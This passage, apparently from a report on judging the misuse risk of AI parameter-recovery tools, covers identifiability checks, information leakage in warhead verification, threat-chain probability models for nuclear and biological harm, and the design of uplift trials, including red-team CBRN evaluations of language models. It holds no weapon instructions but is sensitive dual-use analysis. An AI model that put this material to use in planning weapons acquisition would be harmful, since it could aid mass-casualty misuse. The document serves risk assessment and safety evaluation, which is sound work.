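Learned estimators, which map data directly to a posterior, have a related weakness. They can produce a narrow but wrong posterior when the data are unlike their training simulations, such as measurements from a rare Category 5 storm. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) calls this a "silent failure" because nobody notices it without separate checks.

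### Checks a reviewer can ask for

The best check for identifiability is the profile likelihood. The tester fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the quality of the best fit. *Parameter Identifiability of RNA Dynamics in PDE Transport Models* (2025) explains how to read the plot. A flat profile means the parameter can't be determined from this kind of data, however precise the measurements. A profile that doesn't fall away on one or both sides means the available data are too weak, and a sharp peak means the data identify the parameter. The lime's profile for h is flat because adjusting C can always compensate for a change in h.

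The 95% range ends where the log-likelihood is about 1.92 below its peak, according to *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025). The calculation leaves out the prior, so a range that was narrow only because of a narrow prior will come out wider. It won't reveal correlated errors or a wrong model, because the likelihood is calculated from an assumed error structure and model.

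A flat profile shows that a tool can't recover a quantity from the given data, but other data may still reveal it. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) treats practical identifiability as a property of the model and the dataset together, and shows how to choose experiments that narrow the ranges. The reviewer should therefore ask for a profile based on the best data a user could realistically obtain. For the lime, that data would include its weight.

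Synthetic data provide a test with known answers, as the simulated batteries did for the battery agent. *Identifiability, Sensitivity, and Genetic Algorithms in Bacterial Biofilm Selection Models* (2025) applies the same test to bacterial films. Over many trials, the reported 95% ranges should contain the true value about 95% of the time. But the test can't detect a wrong forward model if the same simulator generates and fits the data, a practice known as the "inverse crime". Gümrükçüoğlu and colleagues avoided it by generating the voltages with a more detailed battery model than the one they fitted.

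Only real measurements can show whether the simulator describes the real system. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends simulating from the prior before any fitting to see whether the results cover the observed data. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes the equivalent check after fitting, with simulations drawn from the posterior. Both checks can catch a model that cannot reproduce the data, but neither would catch the fixed offset, because that simulator reproduces the data perfectly.

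Held-out measurements, which the fit never used, can catch such an error if they come from a different instrument or different conditions. Holding out every tenth point on a voltage curve is a poor choice because those points share the faults of the rest. In the black-hole study, sharper telescope data exposed the error. These data made it possible to separate the black hole's pull from that of the stars, and the three models then gave lower masses than they had with the blurrier data. After Yantovski-Barth and colleagues corrected for the brightness error, each model gave consistent masses across the datasets, though the researchers warn that one of the corrections may be unreliable. The models still disagreed with each other and shared other untested assumptions.

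### What an inspector learns about a warhead

Researchers in warhead verification have stated this problem most formally. A country that dismantles nuclear warheads under a treaty has to convince foreign inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing how they work. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) lists three requirements for an ideal method: it accepts every real warhead, rejects every hoax, and reveals nothing except that verdict.

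Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure for the last requirement. They reject the fall in entropy because an inspector who becomes convinced of a wrong value has less entropy but hasn't learned the secret. Instead they score the inspector's beliefs against the truth:

learning = Σ p_true(θ) · log₂(p₁(θ) / p₀(θ))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the inspector's beliefs before and after the measurement, and p_true describes the actual warheads, which vary slightly from one to the next. If there is a single true value, the learning is the logarithm of the ratio of p₁ to p₀ at that value. For the foam with the misleading 15% shift, the entropy measure gives a gain of 2 bits, while this measure gives a loss of about 4.5 bits.

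*Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider) made the same argument earlier about computer passwords. An attacker is 98% sure that a password is A and gives B and C 1% each. The attacker tries A and fails, so B and C become equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so by the entropy measure nothing leaked. But if the password is C, its probability has gone from 1% to 50%, a gain of 5.6 bits.

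Averaged over many warheads and measurements X, Macdonald and Kemp's measure splits into two parts:

average learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

The first part, "natural learning", is the mutual information between the warhead's properties Θ and the data. The owner can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. The second part, "corrective learning", measures how far the data differ from what the inspector expected. Because corrective learning is never negative, natural learning is a lower bound on what the inspector learns on average, but there is no general upper bound.

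The measure depends on several assumptions. Someone must decide which properties need protecting. The owner can give them different weights, but would probably keep the weights secret, since they show which properties matter most. A reviewer of physics tools should be just as careful with a list of sensitive parameters. The owner must also guess what the inspector already believes, and use the same guess for every method being compared. The basic formula assumes that both sides understand the measurement perfectly.

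Macdonald and Kemp tested the measure on 10,000 simulated warheads, each defined by one secret number. Its correlation with the error in the inspector's estimate was 0.88, against 0.45 for entropy. They then dropped the last assumption by disturbing the data with a secret key. The inspector's estimates settled on values that were off by 9.5 on average, compared with a typical true value of 40. The entropy measure kept rising as if the inspector were learning, while their measure fell in almost every case.

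Assuming that the inspector starts out very ignorant makes the corrective learning large, but it isn't necessarily cautious. Macdonald and Kemp show that the inspector who learns most doesn't necessarily end up knowing most. For example, suppose a novice knows the foam's conductivity to 40% and an expert knows it to 10%. A tool brings the novice to 10% and the expert to 5%. The novice gains 2 bits and the expert only one, but the novice only reaches the expert's starting point. If an error of up to 5% is acceptable for the purpose, the novice's chance of success rises from 10% to 38%, and the expert's from 38% to 68%. A reviewer should therefore report where each kind of user ends up as well as how much they gain.

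### Limiting what a measurement reveals

In the method that Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated, the inspector compares each candidate with a template, a warhead already accepted as genuine. The owner puts a foil of secret composition in the path of the measurement, so the signal depends on both the object and the foil. Identical objects give matching signals, but an inspector who doesn't know the foil's composition can't work out what is in the object. As with the lime, the data determine a combination but not its parts, though here the owner has arranged this deliberately.

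This protection isn't perfect, because the inspector sees the masked signals as well as the verdict. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine several features of a signal into a solvable set of equations. They address this by adding plates of the relevant materials in unknown amounts, so that even a successful calculation gives only an upper limit on the amounts in the warhead.

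Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, also reduce the signal itself. Their circuit counts detector pulses only within windows agreed in advance and discards the rest before anyone can record it. Using only two such counts per object, the circuit distinguished a stand-in for a genuine component from a hoax with high confidence. The paper separates restricting information from encrypting it. The circuit restricts what the inspector receives, but the foil prevents the inspector from interpreting it. The circuit has only about 500 parts, all large enough to examine individually, though nobody has yet defined how to certify them. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

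### What carries over to AI tools

Returning less information also works well for a hosted tool. A buyer checking whether a batch of batteries matches an approved sample needs a yes or no, not the electrode porosity. But if users can ask whether a value lies above a threshold of their choice, each answer gives them up to one bit, and seven answers can narrow a range by a factor of 128. Warhead methods avoid this because the two sides fix the measurements in advance, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that such systems often rely on limited one-time measurements. A hosted service would need a similar limit, which is harder to enforce when a user can open a second account.

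Adding noise to the answers reduces how much they leak on average, which is relevant to a decision about releasing a tool, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is safer. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives the example of a health database that answers a yes-or-no question truthfully two-thirds of the time. Its engineers add a second step that randomly changes half of the yeses to noes, and an attacker's calculated chance of guessing the truth falls from 2/3 to 5/9. But if the truth is no and the first step has wrongly produced a yes, the second step can change it back to no, and the attacker then guesses correctly because of the added noise.

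The measure itself is harder to transfer to physics tools, because a warhead's owner knows the true value and someone reviewing a physics tool often doesn't. Soares and colleagues partly solve this by scoring the attacker's beliefs against the best knowledge available instead of the truth. The reviewer can also use a harmless substitute with a known answer, as in the confirmation test from the previous section.

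The split into natural and corrective learning also loses most of its value here. Macdonald and Kemp show that natural learning is zero for a quantity with only one possible true value, because anyone who knows the true distribution already knows the answer. The foam's conductivity has only one possible true value, so everything a user learns about it is corrective. To calculate how much that is, the reviewer has to assume what the user already believes, because the mathematics doesn't provide that baseline.

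The biggest difference is how much control each party has. The owner of a warhead chooses the foil, the windows and the number of measurements, while the developer of a hosted tool controls at least the answers and the number of queries. Neither of the developer's limits applies to someone who downloads the tool, so how much they learn depends on the quality of their data and of the simulator.

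## Tracing the path from a parameter to harm

To cause harm with a recovered parameter, however accurate, someone also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and usually a way to avoid attention. A threat chain sets out these requirements as a sequence of steps from intention to harm, each of which must succeed. Writing the chain down shows where an actor would use the parameter and whether that step was what stopped them.

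### Writing the chain

A small firm that wants to sell unauthorised copies of a rival's battery faces a chain like this:

1. Decide to do it, and keep at it for long enough.
2. Work out the rival's design, including the porosity of the electrodes.
3. Buy the materials.
4. Get equipment for coating and drying electrodes.
5. Make electrodes with the right porosity.
6. Test the cells and correct what fails.
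7. Sell them before the rival notices.

The assessor marks the step where the firm uses the recovered parameter, then asks whether the firm is limited there by knowledge, material, equipment, fabrication, testing or concealment. The firm uses the porosity at step 2, where it is limited by knowledge. The porosity also saves some work at step 6, because the firm knows what porosity its own electrodes should have. It doesn't help with steps 3, 4 and 7, and at step 5 the firm still has to run a coating line well enough to hit the target.

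As with the yield of the Trinity test, a number can be useless in one chain and useful in another.

Biosecurity researchers write similar chains. One, in a 2024 paper by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, runs from a harmful intention to an idea, to genetic data, to a live organism, and then to testing and release. Because information mainly helps with the early steps, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends analysing the whole chain instead of only testing a model's biological knowledge. Its finding that the models of the time posed no immediate risk is too old to rely on, but the recommendation still makes sense.

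### Multiplying the steps

The chance of completing a chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing that step for an actor who has passed all the earlier ones. Suppose a tool raises one step from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other steps multiply to 0.01:

without the tool: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003

with the tool: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

The risk triples, but it rises by only 0.6 percentage points. A critic will probably quote the tripling and a developer the 0.6 points, so the assessor should report both, along with the size of the harm. If successful misuse would kill a million people, a rise of 0.6 points adds 6,000 expected deaths. The same rise hardly matters if the misuse is copying batteries.

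A tool can multiply a step's chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the chance without the tool. The limit is about 3.3 for a step with a 30% chance and 1.1 for one with a 90% chance. Long chains also call for caution, because an assessor can make any threat look negligible by splitting it into many steps and giving each a 50% chance. Five such steps give an overall chance of about 3%, and ten give about 0.1%.

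Repeated attempts and additional actors change the picture a lot:

| Situation | Chance of at least one success without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, one attempt | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| One actor, ten attempts | 3% | 9% |
| 100 actors, one attempt each | 26% | 60% |
| 1,000 actors, one attempt each | 95% | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 actors, the tool barely changes the chance that somebody succeeds, but the expected number of successes still goes from three to nine.

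The table assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Someone who failed for lack of material will fail again for the same reason, and the police may arrive before the next attempt. If all the actors use the same tool and its forward model is wrong, they may all fail together.

A tool can also increase the number of attempts. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help states to build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others to detect them. They turn the expected number of undetected attempts, R, into the chance of at least one:

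P = 1 − e^(−R)

In the scenario with the fastest AI progress, R is 0.40 over ten years, so P is 33%. If more states try once the odds clearly favour concealment, with attempts rising to as much as four times the original rate, P rises to 76%. The inputs were chosen to be plausible, and the model is not meant as a forecast. But it is realistic that better odds would lead more states to try, and an assessor who looks only at the chance of success per attempt will miss this effect.

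Averages over different actors can be even more misleading. Suppose only one group in ten can do the rest of the chain at all, and those capable groups succeed at it one time in ten. The average for the rest of the chain is 0.01, as before. If the capable groups already have a 0.9 chance of finding the parameter themselves, the total is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 with or without the tool, so there is no uplift. If they have only a 0.1 chance, the tool raises the total from 0.001 to 0.009, a ninefold increase. In both cases, the average chance of finding the parameter across all the groups can be 0.3. The assessor therefore needs to know how likely the capable groups are to find the parameter on their own.

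Some steps are also easy to repeat. An actor with a 30% chance per try has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in six tries. If they can recognise a success, a tool that is right 90% of the time mostly saves them the extra tries.

### Three kinds of actor

These differences are a good reason to write a separate chain for each kind of actor. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, sorts biological threats by the people and money involved. Three of his five categories roughly match the actors who matter for a physics tool. The last two columns of this table contain general expectations, which an assessor should check for the technology in question.

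| Actor | Resources in Righetti's categories | Usual limits | What a recovered parameter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Up to five people with at most a bachelor's degree; $10,000 to $1 million | Nearly every step | Little, unless the tool helps with other steps too |
| Trained small group | Up to tens of people with relevant PhDs; $1 million to $100 million | Material, equipment, fabrication, concealment | Time, and fewer failed trials |
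| State | A world-class team; $100 million to $10 billion | Testing, concealment, sometimes material | Fewer tests, and so less to detect |

Money and training don't guarantee success. Righetti estimates that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The cult failed several times to produce biological agents, then gave up and made a chemical agent.

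The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether AI's harmful capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable novices. According to the report, some experts think the difficulty of getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures still stops novices from making biological or chemical weapons. The report also points out that most evaluations test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, so the results could be too high or too low.

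### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested one step on the path to a nuclear weapon, acquiring the knowledge, separately from the others. France had recently become the fourth country with nuclear weapons, and American analysts wondered how hard it would be for the next one, the "Nth country", to build them. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the public record of the experiment.

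The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. They could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical support, but they had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the team finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. They later learned that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

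The laboratory concluded from this that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The evidence for the design step is strong, though it comes from a single team. The government has withheld the design and most of the conclusions, so outsiders can't check how good the design was.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the other steps. The team built nothing and assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, fabrication shops and explosives plants. According to an appendix on costs, producing the plutonium would be the main expense. The plutonium plants alone would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time and need several hundred people to run them. Three person-years of design is a small part of a project like that.

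James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs, and doubted that just any three would have succeeded. Unlike the original bomb designers, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty more years of published physics to read.

A state with good physicists, then, had a high chance of succeeding at the design step even in 1967, so a tool that makes this step easier can raise that chance only slightly. A novice would gain much more from the tool at this step, but would still need plants to produce the plutonium.

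### What documents leave out

Frank also said that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts about a fission weapon, but that most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) turned this idea into a theory in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, which is anything people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

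The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers had good physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

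The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which weakens this evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and don't say how much of the delay came from missing skills. Dennis gives a better comparison in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. When the United States opened its second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in 1952, the new designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first and weren't short of material or money, but their first two tests still failed. However, they were deliberately trying new designs, which makes failure more likely for anyone.

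Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a state's programme but doesn't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. An assessor who treats missing skill as a permanent barrier therefore goes further than the researchers who made the idea well known.

Tacit knowledge also becomes easier to buy. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine, so a user now only has to learn to use the machine. Parameter-recovery agents are doing something similar with the skill of fitting a simulator. The cosmology agent described earlier worked from a written guide to what experienced modellers know.

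Language models also give some practical advice about laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Advice isn't the same as hands-on skill, but an assessor can no longer dismiss a risk just because the work takes tacit knowledge. The assessor should ask which skill the actor lacks, and whether they could now get it from a machine, a supplier or a chatbot.

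### A complete chain from biosecurity

Righetti's report contains one of the few published chains with a number at every step. It covers attacks by "lone wolves", meaning up to five people without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six quantities:

actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × damage

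Righetti compares today's baseline with a hypothetical AI system that would let another 10% of people with science degrees make a virus in a laboratory, and would also help plan an attack. Where the table gives three figures, they are for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else he counts.

| Quantity | Baseline | With the AI system |
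|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% / 33% / 33% | Same |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| The attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

(Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share of people caught or stopped, but his totals fit much better if these are success rates.)

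In his simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each input, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% without the system and about 1% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

Multiplying the central values gives similar results, 0.17% at baseline and 1.4% with AI. Most of the increase comes from people without PhDs, whose share of the risk rises from about 30% to more than 80%. Someone with only a bachelor's degree is still much less dangerous than a specialist, but such people outnumber specialists by more than a hundred to one. The model also assumes that people without PhDs try twice as often once the task is easier. Without that assumption, the 1.4% would be about 0.8%.

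Many of these inputs are judgements, and the estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI. This sixfold rise is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, which is some reason to trust the relative change more than the absolute level. But the reviewers had read his report and used his model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Righetti also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions from similar models.

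He also estimates how long people with harmful intentions keep trying, based on past terrorist plots, a survey and other sources, and this applies directly to tools that save time. Of those who put in at least a month, about 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. If a tool shortens a project from twelve months to three, four times as many people stay to the end, even if it doesn't otherwise improve their chances. Most parameter-recovery tools mainly save time, so they may affect step 1 of a chain more than the step where the parameter belongs. But this holds only if recovering the parameter took up most of those months, since shortening a one-week task to an hour won't keep anyone from giving up.

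The numbers in the model don't apply to physics, because a small amount of virus can multiply and nuclear material can't. A nuclear version of this chain would need a separate factor for obtaining material, and that factor would be close to zero for almost all of the 220 million people in the table.

### Do material barriers make parameters irrelevant?

Some people conclude that a physics tool can't add to nuclear risk, because no one can build a weapon without fissile material, whatever they know. That is true of a given person if their chance of getting the material is zero. The National Security Archive also considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

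An accurate model can replace physical tests. Allison and Herzog write that simulation can increasingly do what once took full-scale testing, which helps a state avoid activities that others would notice. Tests also use up material, so an actor with little of it benefits from getting the right answer sooner.

The foam from the previous section shows how the usefulness of a parameter depends on the amount of material. The handbook gave the foam's conductivity to within 20%, and the tool gave it to within 5%. Suppose the user starts from the best estimate and works outwards. Each trial uses up one batch of material and works only if the assumed conductivity is within 2% of the true value.

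| Batches of material | Chance of success with the handbook | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 31% |
| 5 | 38% | 95% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The parameter is most useful to someone with a limited amount of material. It doesn't help someone who has none, and it does little more than save time for someone who has plenty.

Simulation is also limited by the need to check the simulator. Dennis reports that 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests served to confirm that computer codes predicted explosions reliably, rather than to try out a particular weapon. Designers at the American laboratories insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the codes still didn't remove the need for human judgement. The Nth Country team thought their own design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. As with the laser fusion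 tools, how much a tool adds to the risk therefore depends largely on whether it comes with someone else's test results or is already calibrated on them.

The claim about material also fails when the parameter concerns how the material is produced. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could guide decisions about enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and that 3D printing might help states make parts that export controls now stop them from obtaining. An assessor who lists "material" as a single step should therefore break it into its own chain of steps and check whether the tool helps with any of them. Even so, Allison and Herzog limit how much technology can help states in their model, because the supply of material would constrain even a superintelligent designer. They also cite a more optimistic researcher, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technology into their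 weapons programmes, as many have before. Iraq, for example, bought key equipment abroad and then needed time to learn to operate it.

A better parameter changes almost nothing for a novice who wants a nuclear weapon, because the main obstacle is getting the material. That argument doesn't hold for technologies whose materials anyone can buy. Material is usually the main obstacle for a trained small group too, but if the group steals or buys a small amount, accurate modelling could decide whether it succeeds. Accurate modelling matters most for a state that already has material, has few test results of its own and wants to avoid a visible test. A state with a long record of testing has less to gain, because it probably has better codes already.

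## Testing for uplift against a baseline

The probabilities in a threat chain are mostly educated guesses. For some steps, an assessor can replace the guess with a measurement by giving one group of people the tool, giving a similar group the ordinary alternatives, and counting how many in each group succeed. The result depends heavily on who takes part, what the second group gets and what counts as success, so the assessor should decide these before collecting data. Someone who chooses the measure of success afterwards can nearly always find one that gives the answer they wanted.

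### Designing a test

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a parameter-recovery agent would help the small firm copy a rival's battery. The participants should have roughly the skills of the firm's staff, say engineering graduates who have never fitted a battery model. The developer assigns them to the groups at random, because people who ask for the AI tool may also be keener or better with computers.

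The control group should have what such a firm would use anyway: a search engine, the published literature, PyBaMM and a good optimiser. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the agent, 20% with standard software and nobody with pen and paper. The uplift over standard software is 20 percentage points, but a control group with only pen and paper would make it look like 40. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against such weak controls. They also recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone, which takes few resources for a modelling agent. If the agent alone also succeeds 40% of the time, the participants are probably just passing on its answers, and people with much less training might do about as well.

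It is hard to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, points out that search engines now contain AI and that participants can use commercial AI tools at home after a session. In this example, if a quarter of the control group secretly used the agent, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to 25%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 15.

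Participants can attempt the real task for a battery, but for a hazardous technology they need a harmless proxy with a similar number of unknowns and similar data. Simulated batteries are a reasonable proxy if the data come from a more detailed simulator than the one participants use. However, batteries have a large open literature for an agent to draw on, so the test may overstate what the agent could do in a less documented field.

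The developer then picks one main outcome, such as recovering three named parameters to within 10% in two days. Time, accuracy and the participants' confidence in their answers are useful secondary outcomes. Finally, the developer decides how large an effect would be "material", meaning large enough to affect a decision. The threat chain helps set this threshold by showing how much a higher success rate at this step would change the chance of completing the whole chain.

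### How many people

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the tool has no effect, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 20% to 40%, this is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 people per group.

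*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims. The last column shows the downside of using that rate.

| Success without the tool | With the tool | People per group, 5% false alarms | People per group, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 | 490 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
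| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 1,930 |

The stricter standard makes sense for a scientific discovery but seems less suitable for a misuse test, where missing real uplift may be much worse than a false alarm. With the same number of participants, a test is more likely to miss real uplift under a stricter standard.

The table also shows that uplift is hard to detect when few people succeed without the tool. If only 2% of novices do, an affordable trial has almost no chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. The developer can choose an easier task or score partial progress, but should first run a small pilot to find out how often people succeed without the tool.

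### Tests with written plans

Researchers can't ethically let participants carry out an attack, so several studies have asked them to plan one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise an early example from 2024. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated the viability of the plans, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time). With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

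Gupta and colleagues' own study, published by Amazon in July 2026, is far larger. It tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (the "CBRN" of the title), using criteria in three categories:

- *Category A, participants.* They must be non-experts with some relevant education. For most domains, that meant at least one college course in the subject but no completed degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum.
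- *Category B, threats.* The plans must cover several steps of a threat chain, and the weapon must be one intended to cause at least 100 casualties.
- *Category C, the model.* The core criterion is material uplift over public tools. Three supporting criteria cover whether the model teaches at an expert's level, whether it gives actual instructions, and whether the resulting plans are likely to work.

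Uplift counts as material only if the difference from the baseline on at least one metric is both statistically significant and large enough. It must be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, each must be significant at the 0.25% level. The difference must also be at least 10% of the metric's range, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

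The participants worked in three groups. A control group planned for one day with a search engine, and a treatment group planned for one day with the model. A crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. "Generative" uplift compares the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model. "Revisionist" uplift compares the crossover group's revised plans with its first drafts. The rule for material uplift requires both.

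The distinction matters because the two measures showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. But the revisionist measure is flawed because the crossover group got four extra hours as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement could be partly due to having a second day. Adding a fourth group that revised with a search engine would fix this.

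More than 7,000 people were invited to the study, and those who took part as "red teams", people playing the attacker, produced 527 plans. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531.) Sixty-seven experts, some in the science and others in terrorism and security, scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Each plan got four to six ratings, and an extra expert rated it when the others disagreed strongly.

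| Domain | Material uplift | Rated at expert level | Plans likely enough to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | On both measures |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

Only the first result column measures uplift, because the supporting criteria don't use the control group. The criterion for actual instructions is particularly weak. A conversation passes if it contains one word from a list that includes "steps" and "procedure" and one from a list that includes "gram" and "liter", so a bread recipe would probably pass. The rate was 96% to 98% in every domain, so it shows almost nothing about how the domains differ.

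The radiological finding is also less clear than the table suggests. The paper describes it mainly as generative uplift in technical quality, but the rule also requires revisionist uplift. A summary in the appendix puts the domain only "slightly above" the threshold. Still, acting on the finding was reasonable. Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

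The nuclear result provides very little evidence about physics tools, because those participants planned how to obtain and move material, not how to design or model anything. An AI model that is useless for that kind of planning could still be very good at design and modeling.

Gupta and colleagues also excluded people with more training, partly because their existing skills would inflate the measured effect. This reason is unconvincing, because an equally trained control group would have the same skills. Their better reason is that, under most developers' policies, the question is whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. But a recovered parameter often helps trained groups and states more than novices, so a physics tool also needs to be tested with skilled users.

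The biggest limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions, which varied a lot with the kind of expert. For the biological plans made with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and the security experts at about 20%. A written plan can't show whether its author could buy the materials, keep equipment running or notice a mistake. Parameter recovery is easier to test in this respect, because a recovered number can be compared with the true value.

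### Tests in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions of practical work in a real laboratory over eight weeks. All the novices had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on who had used a chatbot before. Both groups had the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

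The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants got the objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI.

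Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because success was rarer than expected, not because the planning was careless. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and professional forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

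The partial results are more informative. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, modest uplift seems more likely than none.

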